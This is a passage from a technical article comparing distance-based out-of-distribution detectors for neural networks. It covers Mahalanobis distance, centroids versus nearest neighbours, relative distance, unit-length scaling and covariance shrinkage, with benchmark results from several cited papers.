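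The best-known self-supervised detector seems to contradict the dog example. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster of contrastively trained embeddings, and it worked best with a single cluster ($K = 1$) for all the training data. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues call this an odd choice, but they also found that $K = 1$ was best in almost every test with SimCLR embeddings and the Mahalanobis distance.

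They suggest that there is no point in telling overlapping clusters apart. This explains why extra centroids don't help, but not why one centroid works well. A possible answer is in the earlier example, where the airplane at (−3, 8) had a squared distance of 64.5 to the cat centroid.

If a single centroid at (0, 0) replaces the cat and dog centroids, the gap between the classes raises the variance along the first number from 2 to 6, and the airplane scores $9/6 + 64/1 = 65.5$. The score is still high because the airplane differs from the training data in a direction in which neither cats nor dogs vary much. A single centroid misses OOD inputs that fall between the groups, as in the dog example, but detects inputs outside the region that the groups cover together.

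Sehwag and colleagues have some evidence that real images behave like the airplane. They found the directions in which CIFAR-10 embeddings vary most and least, and checked how well each direction alone separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The directions with the most variance, which the Mahalanobis distance weights least, separated the two datasets worst.

Covariance estimation may also be a factor. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues gave each cluster its own covariance matrix. With ten clusters on CIFAR-10, each matrix is estimated from about 5,000 images, compared with 50,000 for a single cluster. With SimCLR, the Mahalanobis results got worse as the number of clusters grew, while the results for cosine similarity, which compares only the angles between vectors and needs no covariance, generally improved.

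A single centroid is not a safe default. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data, the best combination was cross-entropy training, class centroids and cosine similarity. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner", and their results also changed with the size of the network.

### Building an input from several centres

k-means gives each example to one cluster, even if it lies halfway between two. Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*, use a method called NNK-Means that describes each example as a mixture of a few nearby centres. The set of centres is called a dictionary. In its basic form, the method looks for a dictionary $D$ and weights $W$ that reproduce the training embeddings $X$ as closely as possible:

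$$\min_{D,\,W} \lVert X - DW \rVert^2$$

All weights must be zero or positive, and each example may use at most $k$ centres. Training alternates between finding the best weights for the current centres and the best centres for the current weights. A new input's distance score is its reconstruction error, which measures how badly the dictionary reproduces it.

Applying this formula to the raw vectors would bring back the problem of the empty midpoint, because half of the left-hand dog centre plus half of the right-hand one gives exactly (0, 0). NNK-Means instead measures similarity with a kernel function. If the kernel treats distant points as almost entirely dissimilar, neither centre helps to reconstruct the midpoint, and its error stays high.

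Gulati and colleagues tested the method on text, using the same sentence embeddings for every detector. They treated some topics or customer requests as in-distribution classes and the rest as out-of-distribution. The figures are AUROCs in percent. For the first two datasets, half the classes were in-distribution.

| Detector | 20 Newsgroups | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one centroid per class | 73.16 | 92.63 | 97.81 |
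| k-means | 81.94 | 92.34 | 97.89 |
| Nearest training example | 81.40 | 92.34 | 97.89 |
| NNK-Means | 81.00 | 92.68 | 98.16 |

NNK-Means is at most slightly better than plain k-means here. Its advantage was larger on embeddings from a language model not trained on the task, where it scored 72.49% on 20 Newsgroups, compared with 68.59% for k-means and 58.77% for the Mahalanobis distance. More strikingly, k-means matched the nearest-neighbour score on CLINC150 with 2,000 centres instead of all 15,000 examples. The match on Banking77 is much less impressive because k-means used 4,000 centres for roughly 4,500 examples.

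### How many clusters

Gulati and colleagues chose the number of centres by trying several values, from 500 to 4,000 for k-means, and keeping the one with the best AUROC on a validation set. Computing an AUROC requires OOD examples, and theirs came from the same withheld classes as the OOD examples in the test. The nearest-neighbour detector did not benefit from this tuning, because they fixed $k$ at 1.

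Another approach is to aim for as many centroids as there are classes. Salhab, Ameyed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence*, link each SimCLR embedding to its nearest neighbours, use an algorithm to find densely linked groups, and take the centroids of these groups. The algorithm determines the number of groups, but the result depends on how many neighbours each embedding is linked to. On CIFAR-100, five neighbours gave 167 groups, seven gave 109 and nine gave 90. Salhab and colleagues chose seven because 109 was closest to the true 100 classes. Unlabelled data has no known class count to aim for, so their AUROC of 0.999 (CIFAR-10 against house numbers) is weak evidence of how well the method would work on such data. They quote 0.996 for SSD on the same easy pair.

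Choosing the number of clusters that gives the best separation needs only ID data, but it may not give the best detection. The SimCLR embeddings had poorly separated classes and still supported good detection with one centroid. A cautious procedure is to compare a few values on OOD data that differ from the final test data, and to prefer the smallest number that does about as well as the best.

### Rare groups and extreme examples

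A class centroid gives a rare class its own reference point, however few examples it has. With k-means, a rare class may end up sharing a centre with a larger neighbour, because k-means minimises the total squared distance to the centres and a small group contributes little to that total. Members of the rare class then get high distance scores and cause false alarms.

Neighbour scores have a similar weakness when $k$ is large. If a rare breed of dog has 20 training images and $k$ is 50, the fiftieth neighbour of a new dog of that breed must come from another group, so even a typical dog looks unfamiliar. Sun and colleagues chose $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, but $k = 1,000$ for ImageNet, which is about the size of a class. Their datasets are balanced or nearly so, and such a large $k$ would be risky on imbalanced data. Random sampling makes the problem worse, because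 a 1% sample misses a group of 50 examples entirely about 60% of the time.

Gulati and colleagues also describe a version of NNK-Means that removes centres used by few training examples. On 20 Newsgroups it kept fewer than 100 centres with no clear loss of AUROC. Such a centre may be redundant, but it may also be the only one that represents a rare group, and removing it would barely change an average over all test inputs.

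Extreme training examples make unfamiliar regions look familiar. Suppose 999 training embeddings have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 along some direction, and one corrupted image lies at 100. The centroid moves only to 0.1, but the variance rises to about 11, so squared Mahalanobis distances along this direction shrink to about one eleventh of their previous values. With a nearest-neighbour score and $k = 1$, only inputs close to the corrupted image wrongly look familiar. A larger $k$ prevents this, but it can also make inputs from rare groups look unfamiliar.

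Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that extreme training embeddings were on average farther from ID test images than from near-OOD ones. Their method keeps these examples but limits how far each coordinate can be from its training mean. A chosen percentage of the training deviations fall below this limit. If the mean is 0.4 and the limit is 0.6, a stored value of 1.7 becomes 1.0 and a value of −0.5 becomes −0.2. The method does not change test inputs.

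On ImageNet, clipping extreme values lowered the FPR95 of the k-NN detector by 5.65 percentage points for photographs of plants and animals, which Liu and colleagues count as near-OOD. It added about four seconds to a run of more than four minutes. SSD improved much less. Clipping risks harming rare groups, because a small but legitimate cluster far from the overall mean looks just like a set of extreme values. Liu and colleagues report averages over whole datasets, which would not reveal this harm.

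### Centroids or neighbours

Centroids are preferable when memory is tight, when classes are compact, or when some classes have very few examples. Neighbours are the better choice when classes have irregular shapes or several groups and there is room to store a fair sample of the training data. Comparisons on the same network mostly favour neighbours, but by very different margins (AUROC in percent):

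| Source | ID data and training | Mahalanobis | k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 86.50 | 94.55 |
| Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-10, SupCon | 97.15 | 97.93 |
| Sun and colleagues | ImageNet-1K, cross-entropy | 55.47 | 84.37 |
| Sun and colleagues | ImageNet-1K, SupCon | 80.09 | 90.91 |
| Liu and colleagues | ImageNet-1K | 91.38 | 91.09 |

Results vary widely between OOD datasets, which the averages don't show. In the first row, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 9% of house numbers at the usual threshold and k-NN accepted 28%. On LSUN, a set of scene photographs, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 68% and k-NN 19%. An operator who expects a particular kind of OOD input should test on similar data rather than rely on the average.

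The ImageNet figures are also inconsistent. Both papers used a 50-layer ResNet and largely the same OOD datasets, and their k-NN results are close if one uses the SupCon network from Sun and colleagues, but their Mahalanobis results differ by 11 points or more. Krumpl and colleagues also got much better ImageNet results with the plain distance, though on other OOD datasets, so the very low 55.47% is not typical of centroids in general.

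Part of the advantage of k-NN may come from scaling the feature vectors to length 1 rather than from using neighbours. When Sun and colleagues left out this scaling on their SupCon network for ImageNet, the FPR95 of k-NN rose by about 61 percentage points to nearly 100%, compared with 63% for the Mahalanobis detector on the same network.

Speed depends heavily on the software. Sun and colleagues used an optimised search library for k-NN, which took 10 milliseconds per ImageNet image, including the time to run the network, compared with 36 for the Mahalanobis distance. When Liu and colleagues tested five OOD datasets, k-NN took 258 seconds and SSD took 75. On CLINC150, Gulati and colleagues measured 7.0 seconds for the nearest-neighbour score, 0.6 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.7 for k-means.

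## Which directions and lengths the distance should count

Scaling embeddings to length 1 may explain part of the advantage that neighbours have over centroids, and it changes how the detector measures distance, not which points it measures from. In the plain Mahalanobis distance, an embedding's length affects the score, and the squared deviations in every direction are added up after each is divided by the variance in that direction. Either choice can make the detector miss an OOD input.

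### One direction among a thousand

If the embeddings of a class are Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the centroid is a sum of $d$ independent terms, one per direction. Each term is the square of a standard normal variable, so it has mean 1 and variance 2. The sum therefore has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. With $d = 1{,}000$, the squared distances of ID inputs average 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45.

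Suppose that OOD inputs differ from ID inputs in only one direction, where they lie 5 standard deviations from the centroid. A detector that used only this direction would have an AUROC above 0.999. But the shift adds an average of only $5^2 = 25$ to the squared distance over all directions, which is little more than half the standard deviation of that squared distance, so the AUROC of the full distance is about 0.65.

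The same sum detects small shifts very well when they occur in every direction. A shift of half a standard deviation is hard to detect in any one direction, but across all 1,000 directions it adds 250 to the score, and the AUROC is again above 0.999. How well the plain distance works therefore depends on whether an OOD input differs from the training data a lot in a few directions or a little in many.

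Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, simulated the unfavourable case. They drew two classes in 1,024 dimensions, centred at −1 and 1 along the first dimension and at the same point in all the others. The standard deviation was 0.25 in every dimension. The OOD inputs were centred at −3 and 3, 8 standard deviations from the nearest class centre. This shift adds 64 to a score whose standard deviation is about 45, so the calculation above predicts an AUROC of about 83.4%, close to the 83.13% they measured.

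### Subtracting the distance to all the data

Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance. It takes the squared distance $d_c^2(x)$ to the nearest class and subtracts the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data:

$$R(x) = \min_c d_c^2(x) - d_0^2(x), \qquad d_0^2(x) = \big(f(x)-\mu_0\big)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_0\big)$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the centroid and covariance of all the training embeddings together. Apart from a constant, the difference compares the embedding's probability under its nearest class with its probability under the training data as a whole.

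In the simulation, the two Gaussians are almost identical in the 1,023 dimensions that the classes share, so the noise from these dimensions cancels in the relative distance. Along the first dimension, each class has a variance of 0.0625 and the whole dataset has a variance of 1.0625. An OOD input at 3 adds about 65 to the class distance and about 8.5 to the overall distance, so its relative distance is roughly 56. ID inputs have relative distances around zero, and the AUROC rises to 100%.

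To see whether real embeddings behave like this, Ren and colleagues split the distance into its directions. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are perpendicular directions along which the training deviations are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance along its eigenvector. If $l_j$ is how far an embedding lies from the centroid along eigenvector $j$, then

$$d_c^2(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

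With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the OOD images had clearly larger distance terms on average in the 120 or so directions with the most variance. In the remaining directions, the two datasets had similar terms, which added noise to the total. Subtracting the overall distance from the plain distance reduced those terms to nearly zero and raised the AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%.

Keeping only the leading directions gives most of this gain. The AUROC peaked at 79.72% with the top 76 directions and fell as more were added. Finding that peak required the OOD test images, whereas the relative distance doesn't require choosing how many directions to keep.

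The next table gives AUROCs in percent for networks trained from scratch. The CIFAR figures differ slightly from those above, and this discrepancy is in the paper itself. In the last row, the inputs are DNA sequences of 250 letters, with ten classes of bacteria as ID and 60 other classes as OOD.

| ID data | OOD data | Plain distance | Relative distance | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
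| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.91 | 81.01 | 80.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.49 | 89.71 | 89.27 |
| Known bacteria | Other bacteria | 53.10 | 68.98 | 66.53 |

The relative distance is much better than the plain distance in two of the three rows, but it beats softmax confidence by only 0.4 to 2.5 points, which is a small gain for a method that requires two covariance matrices.

The relative distance helped more with general-purpose networks that had not yet been trained on the task. On CLINC150, the dataset of customer requests, it raised the AUROC of a pretrained language model from 75.48% to 91.98%. After the model was fine-tuned on the ID classes, the plain distance reached 97.92% and the relative distance 97.62%. Across the six comparisons with fine-tuned networks, the relative distance did better in three and worse in three. One of the three better results repeats the figures for the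 same network before fine-tuning, so it may be a copying error. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't help tell classes apart, which leaves little noise to subtract.

The bacteria are the exception. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%, but the plain distance's AUROC fell from 66.19% to 53.10%, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the decline. The relative distance's AUROC rose along with accuracy and then levelled off.

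### What the subtraction throws away

The overall covariance $\Sigma_0$ equals the tied covariance $\Sigma$ plus the spread of the class centroids around the overall mean. With $C$ classes, the centroids differ in at most $C - 1$ directions. In coordinates where every direction has a within-class variance of 1, all other directions contribute equally to the class distance and the overall distance, so their contributions cancel in the relative distance. The relative distance therefore depends only on the differences between the logits of the Gaussian classifier that Lee and colleagues used to justify the method.

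In effect, the subtraction removes the part of the distance that a classifier's output cannot show. This can make an outlier look familiar. The airplane from the cat-and-dog example, at (−3, 8), has a squared distance of 64.5 from the cats and 65.5 from a single centroid for all the data, so its relative distance is −1. A cat exactly at the cat centroid has a relative distance of about −0.7. The airplane therefore looks slightly more familiar than that cat, because it is unusual in a direction in which cats and dogs do not differ.

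The relative distance still differs from softmax confidence, which always rises as the logit gap widens. In the simulation, OOD inputs have logit gaps about three times as large as those of ID inputs, so softmax confidence would be highest for the OOD inputs. The relative distance flags these gaps as abnormally large.

### Leading or trailing directions

Kamoi and Kobayashi reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which directions matter. They used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD, and split its 512 feature directions into the nine with the most variance and the other 503. The nine held about 70% of the variance within classes, but a distance using only them gave an AUROC of 88.09%. Using only the other 503 gave 94.05%, slightly more than using all 512 (93.92%).

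They ran a similar split for classification, this time without subtracting the class centroids. A simple classifier reached 94.1% accuracy with the nine leading directions, the same as with all 512. With the other 503, it reached 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. The directions that helped most to detect house-number images were therefore nearly useless for telling the ten classes apart. House-number images varied more than CIFAR-10 images even along directions in which the training data hardly varied.

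Separate class centroids also proved unnecessary. Distance to a single centroid, which Kamoi and Kobayashi call the marginal Mahalanobis distance, had the same AUROC as distance to the nearest class centroid, 93.92%. They conclude that the detector works because it uses information that the classifier does not use, not because it measures the classifier's confidence.

If so, adding a confidence score should help, and it usually did. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a detector tuned on house numbers, the full 2018 method detected LSUN's scene photographs with an AUROC of 86.1%, ODIN with 81.1%, and the two combined with 98.4%. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, however, the combination reached only 51.9%.

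The disagreement may arise because house numbers are far-OOD for CIFAR-10, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are near-OOD for each other. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal shares colours, textures and backgrounds with the training images and differs mainly in the features that separate objects, whereas a house number also differs in many other ways. To test this explanation, the next table compares class centroids with a single centroid (AUROC in percent).

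| Source | ID data | OOD data | Class centroids | Single centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamoi and Kobayashi | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (far) | 93.92 | 93.92 |
| Ren and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 88.49 | 83.81 |
| Ren and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 74.91 | 52.88 |

Ignoring the classes does not lower detection performance on the far-OOD images, but it lowers performance by 5 to 22 points on the near-OOD ones. This fits the explanation, although the two papers used different networks and neither tested the same split of directions on both kinds of OOD data.

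Results on ImageNet weakly support the same conclusion. Müller and Hein tested both distances on 44 ImageNet models. On near-OOD images, the relative distance lowered the average FPR95 from 62.5% to 58.8%. Their averages over all the datasets imply that it raised FPR95 on far-OOD images by about one percentage point. Both changes were much larger for one 101-layer ResNet, whose FPR95 fell from 73.1% to 62.8% on near-OOD images and rose from 27.7% to 50.8% on far-OOD images.

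But nearness cannot be the whole explanation, because Sehwag and colleagues found the leading directions least useful on this same pair, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained their network without labels, so its leading directions need not be the ones that separate the classes. Which directions are useful depends on both the OOD data and how the network was trained, and an operator usually knows only the training in advance.

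### When length passes for familiarity

The choice of directions does not explain why the plain distance works well on some ImageNet models and badly on others. Müller and Hein tested SwinV2-B, a large image network that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly. With the plain distance at the usual threshold, it accepted 58.2% of the OOD images in NINCO. A vision transformer (ViT) with a lower accuracy of 84.5% accepted only 31.3%.

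The difference comes from training, not architecture. The better detector was trained with a recipe called "augreg", a tuned combination of altered training images and regularisation. Another ViT, fine-tuned differently from the same pretrained network, classified slightly better (85.1%) but accepted 69.8% of NINCO images.

What sets the good ViT apart is the length, or norm, of its embeddings. If a class is Gaussian in many dimensions, the squared lengths of its embeddings should stay close to

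$$\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances over all coordinates. Random deviations in a thousand directions largely average out, so very long and very short embeddings should be rare. The good ViT roughly follows this pattern. In SwinV2-B, lengths vary strongly both within and between classes, and they have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a Gaussian.

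Müller and Hein also measured how much each class's variance differs from the shared variance by averaging the squared relative difference over many directions. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the good ViT. Taking square roots gives a typical error in the tied covariance of about 50% for a class in SwinV2-B and about 22% for one in the ViT.

As a result, the score partly measures length. In SwinV2-B, longer embeddings tended to get larger distance scores, whether the image was ID or OOD. When Müller and Hein doubled the length of the NINCO embeddings, the detector rejected all of them. It accepted all of them when the length was halved, and it also accepted an all-zero embedding.

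This last result follows from summing over directions. Each of the 1,024 directions in a SwinV2-B embedding adds 1 on average to a training image's squared Mahalanobis distance from its centroid, so the average total is 1,024. An embedding of zeros differs from the nearest centroid only by the centroid itself. If that squared distance is 400, the zeros score as far more familiar than a typical training image. A score as low as 400 would be extremely unusual under the Gaussian model, but the detector flags only large scores.

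Real inputs can fall into this gap without anyone intending it. Images in a single colour produce little activity in a network and tend to have short embeddings. Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled 17 simple tests of this kind, using synthetic images that any detector should reject. Müller and Hein count a test as failed if the detector accepts at least 10% of the images. By this standard, a detector using the plain distance failed 10 of the 17 tests with SwinV2-B and 14 with a ViT pretrained with CLIP.

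### Scaling to unit length

The fix, which Müller and Hein call Mahalanobis++, is to divide every embedding by its length before doing anything else:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

Scaling to unit length turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into (0.6, 0.8), so only the direction from the origin counts. The detector computes the centroids and the tied covariance from the scaled training embeddings and scales each new embedding the same way. Scaled embeddings can't be exactly Gaussian because they lie on a sphere, but in most models they were closer to Gaussian than the unscaled ones. In SwinV2-B, the class variances' deviation from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12.

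With scaled embeddings, SwinV2-B accepted 31.3% of NINCO instead of 58.2%. It passed all 17 tests with synthetic images, and so did the CLIP model. The gains were consistent across the 44 models, although the size varied:

| Models and OOD data | FPR95, plain (%) | FPR95, unit length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 44-model average, five OOD datasets | 42.5 | 34.9 |
| 44-model average, NINCO only | 53.8 | 42.9 |
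| SwinV2-B, NINCO | 58.2 | 31.3 |
| ViT with augreg, NINCO | 31.3 | 35.7 |

Scaling improved average performance across the five datasets for 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions were ViTs trained with augreg, whose embeddings already had regular lengths, so scaling discarded information without correcting anything. The third was a standard 50-layer ResNet, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

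Scaling changed the result most for a ResNet trained with SupCon. The plain distance accepted 95.5% of the OOD images, which makes it useless as a detector. Scaling the embeddings reduced this to 44.5%, slightly better than the 47.0% for k-NN, which already uses scaled embeddings. Over all 44 models, k-NN accepted an average of 48.9%, compared with 34.9% for the scaled Mahalanobis distance. On these models, much of the apparent weakness of centroids came from the lengths of the embeddings.

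Scaling also helps to explain the plain distance's poor results on CIFAR-100, where Krumpl and colleagues found that it performed far worse than softmax confidence. *MahaVar* reports a similar gap there, with an AUROC of 66.85% for the plain distance and 78.71% for softmax. Scaling raised the distance's AUROC to 82.75%.

The relative distance adds little once the embeddings are scaled to unit length. In Müller and Hein's study, using the relative distance on scaled embeddings gave an average FPR95 of 38.9%, four points worse than scaling alone. The two methods were practically equal on near-OOD images (53.3% and 52.9%), so the loss came from far-OOD images, where discarding the directions that classes share does the most harm.

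### Estimating the covariance from few examples

All these distances rely on a covariance matrix, and a new system may have very little data to estimate it from. A chatbot developer, for example, may have only five sample sentences for each kind of request. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) studied this case in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, using RoBERTa, a language model whose embeddings have 768 numbers.

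A covariance matrix estimated from $n$ examples can have nonzero variance in at most $n - 1$ directions, so with 60 examples at least 709 of the 768 directions appear to have none. The matrix then has no inverse, and the pseudoinverse usually used instead gives these directions zero weight. An input can therefore deviate along them by any amount without raising its score, even though deviations in directions where the training data never vary would seem the most suspicious.

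In an experiment by Talur and colleagues, five examples per class were enough to learn a good embedding but too few to estimate its covariance. They trained the model on five examples per class, then changed only the data used to compute the covariance matrix. The AUROC rose from 84.98% with 60 examples to 98.92% with about 30,000, close to the 99.8% of a model trained on the full dataset.

They blame the missing inverse, but most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples, when the matrix still had no inverse in 768 dimensions. This suggests a slightly different explanation, that detection needs a fair sample of the important directions rather than a full-rank matrix.

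Shrinkage fills in the missing directions by mixing the estimated covariance with a round cloud of the same average variance:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

The matrix $I$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the estimated variances are 4 in one direction and 0 in the other, so their average is 2. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the variances become 3.8 and 0.2. A deviation of 1 in the second direction then adds $1/0.2 = 5$ to the squared distance, whereas it would add nothing with the pseudoinverse.

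The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates $\alpha$ from the training sample by minimising the expected squared error of the covariance estimate. A cruder alternative keeps the diagonal of the covariance matrix and sets all other entries to zero, which ignores correlations. The table gives average AUROCs (in percent) over 20 repetitions with five examples per class.

| Dataset | Examples in total | Plain covariance | Diagonal only | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf | Softmax confidence |
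|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 classes | 15 | 71.39 | 94.79 | 94.94 | 94.93 | 92.96 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.63 | 90.46 | 90.23 | 90.23 | 89.27 |
| ROSTD, all classes | 60 | 85.13 | 93.87 | 94.39 | 94.33 | 92.13 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.34 | 94.42 | 94.84 | 94.76 | 94.08 |

All three corrections make the distance usable when there are only a few dozen examples, and they perform about equally well. With 750 examples, they add at most half a point. With 1,500 examples on CLINC150 (ten per class), the plain covariance did as well as the corrected ones. The distance leads softmax confidence by only one or two points on the three smaller datasets, where results varied by about three points between repetitions.

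### Using the distances to the other classes

The detectors described so far compute a distance to every class and keep only the smallest. *MahaVar* also uses how much these distances differ. An ID image is usually close to one centroid and far from the others, while an OOD image tends to be fairly far from every centroid, so its distances are more alike.

The method starts from embeddings of unit length and subtracts the variance of the squared distances across classes. With larger scores meaning less familiar, this is

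$$D_{\text{var}}(x) = \min_c d_c^2(x) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[d_c^2(x)\big]$$

The weight $\alpha$ here is different from the one in shrinkage. If ten centroids all lie at a squared distance of 100 from one another, an image exactly on one centroid has one squared distance of 0 and nine of 100, which gives a variance of 900. The variance is zero for an image equally far from all ten.

Such regular spacing is only partly artificial, because late in training classifiers tend towards neural collapse, in which the embeddings of each class shrink towards their centroid and the centroids become equally distant from one another. *MahaVar* proves that, under neural collapse, the variance is proportional to the share of an embedding's squared length that lies in the directions spanned by the centroids. This share was higher on average for ID data than for OOD data in all 22 combinations of network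 and dataset whose embeddings had at least as many coordinates as there were classes. This fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that house numbers stood out mainly in directions the classifier did not need.

The variance is a poor score on its own, with an AUROC of 59.91% on ImageNet. Adding it to the plain distance raised the average AUROC over three networks from 80.24% to 86.76%. Adding it to the scaled distance raised the average only from 87.75% to 88.64%, so the variance and the scaling partly correct the same problem.

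The benefit also depends on the number of dimensions in the embedding. A thousand centroids at equal distances from one another need at least 999 dimensions, and the ViT's embedding in this comparison has only 768. Its AUROC rose by 0.30 points, while the two networks with more than 1,000 dimensions gained about 1.2 points each.

### Choosing a correction without OOD data

A correction is more useful in practice if ID data alone can settle how to apply it.

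| Correction | What remains to choose | Are ID data enough to choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only some directions | How many, and which | No |
| Relative distance | Nothing | Yes, but its benefit depends on the OOD data |
| Scaling to unit length | Nothing | Yes |
| Shrinkage | The weight $\alpha$ | Yes, with Ledoit–Wolf |
| Variance across classes | The weight $\alpha$ | No |

*MahaVar* tuned its weight on validation sets that include OOD images, and the best value ranged from 0.05 to 0.1 across networks. At 0.2, one network's validation AUROC fell from 92.75% to 89.30%. A version that uses a ratio instead of a weighted difference needs no weight and did about as well on one ResNet (88.40% against 88.24%). The ratio version would be the safer choice if this result holds for other networks.

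Scaling embeddings to unit length is the best-supported default, but a developer can use the training data to identify models that may not need it. This involves plotting the lengths of the training embeddings by class and checking whether they vary much more than they would under a Gaussian. Among the models for which Müller and Hein report the departure of class variances, the only one that scaling did not help had a value of 0.05, and all the others had at least 0.12. Because this pattern rests on a single exception, it is a useful warning sign but not a tested rule.

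Shrinkage is worth using when the number of training examples is not well above the number of coordinates. Its weight is chosen to make the covariance accurate, which is not quite the same as making detection accurate, but the difference was negligible in the chatbot tests. The relative distance is harder to justify as a default. It suits a network that has had little training on the task and is expected to receive mostly near-OOD inputs, but that expectation is a guess about future inputs.

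## What the embedding keeps and what it discards

In the cat-and-dog example, the detector caught the airplane only because the embedding had a second number that the classifier did not use. If training had not produced that number, the airplane's embedding would be −3 instead of (−3, 8), one unit from the cat centroid at −2, and its squared Mahalanobis distance would fall from 64.5 to 0.5. No choice of centroids, directions or scaling can fix this, because any detector that uses only the embedding gives the same score to two inputs with the same embedding.

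### Dogs among the cats

Li and colleagues produced this failure with real photographs. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then used dogs as the OOD class. The dogs' embeddings overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Nothing in the training rewarded features that separate cats from dogs, since fur and a face are presumably enough to tell a cat from a truck, and dogs have both.

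This test is deliberately hard, with three classes and an OOD class that closely resembles one of them. To see how much the problem matters in larger models, Li and colleagues used two ResNets and two ViTs trained on ImageNet-1K. For each model, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labeled embeddings of both ID and OOD images, then tested it on held-out embeddings of both. Because a deployed detector never has labeled OOD embeddings, they treat the oracle's remaining error, 1 minus its AUROC, as irreducible for every detector that uses the same features.

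"Irreducible" is slightly too strong. A linear classifier separates two groups with a flat boundary, while a distance detector draws a closed one around the ID data. If ID embeddings lie near 0 and OOD embeddings are split evenly between values near −5 and near 5, a linear classifier does no better than chance, but distance from 0 separates the groups perfectly. Li and colleagues call the oracle only a proxy for the best possible performance, but it is a reasonable estimate of the limit, since the best real detector scored below it on every model in their later test of scale.

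### Directions chosen with hindsight

Sometimes the embedding contains the difference between ID and OOD inputs, but the distance gives it too little weight. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues computed the directions of greatest variance for the ID and OOD embeddings together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC on each OOD dataset. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the ViTs, it closed nearly all of the gap between the distance and the oracle.

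For the smaller ViT, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses only ID data to determine which directions to discount, gave the ViTs little or no improvement.

Another experiment supports this. For a 50-layer ResNet, Li and colleagues gradually blended the tied covariance with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into the Euclidean distance. With each step, the Gaussian model fitted the in-distribution embeddings worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved. How much the training data vary along a direction is therefore only a rough guide to how useful that direction will be for detection.

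### Larger models and broader training

A network that learns more features should have fewer blind spots, and this is roughly what happens, though the improvement is slow. Li and colleagues compared twelve models, up to a very large ViT pretrained with DINOv2, a method that learns from a huge image collection without labels. Even this ViT had an irreducible error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. In AUROC terms, the oracle would put more than one in twenty random pairs of ID and OOD images in the wrong order, even though it was trained on labelled examples of both. The real detectors did worse, largely because they used unhelpful directions in the embedding.

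Pretraining can also make results look better than they are. In a wider comparison of 54 models, Li and colleagues used softmax confidence as the score. Among the weaker models, AUROC rose roughly in line with classification accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, it depended more on the pretraining data, and it jumped for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplies the images in ImageNet-OOD. Those images were not new to these models, even though they fell outside the 1,000 final classes, so a high AUROC is weak evidence that such a model would detect an unfamiliar object.

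Another way to broaden the features is to train the classifier with an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more. The extra class helps only if its examples resemble the OOD inputs the network later receives.

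### Feature collapse

Feature collapse happens when a network maps visibly different inputs to nearly the same embedding. This can help a classifier, which doesn't need to preserve differences that don't affect the label. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith et al., 2021) illustrates it with two round clusters of points on a plane. A network trained to separate the clusters mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and a point that had been far from both clusters ended up on top of one of them.

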